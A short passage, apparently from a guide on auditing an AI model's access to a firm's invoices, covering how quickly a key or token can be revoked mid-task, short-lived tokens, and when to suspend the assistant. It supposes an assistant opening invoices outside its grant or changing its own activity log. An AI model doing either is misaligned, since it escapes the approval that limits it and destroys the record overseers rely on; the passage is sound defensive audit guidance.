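| Revoke mid-task | The firm must disable the key, which stops everything else that uses it | Takes up to 30 minutes | Takes up to 30 minutes, or seconds if the service checks each read |

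With a one-minute limit, even the third version fails the revocation test unless the invoice service checks that the task is still open. The firm could add that check or issue tokens that last less than a minute. With such short-lived tokens, the assistant would need a new one for almost every step.

A firm that fails one test can sometimes keep its assistant running. A slow cancellation may be tolerable for a few days if the assistant can only read 12 invoices. But the firm should suspend the assistant until someone fixes the problem if it can open invoices outside the grant, because Dana's approval no longer limits what it can do, or if it can change the log, because nobody can rely on the record of what it did.

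The auditor should repeat the tests after any change to the assistant's software, its tools or the access rules.
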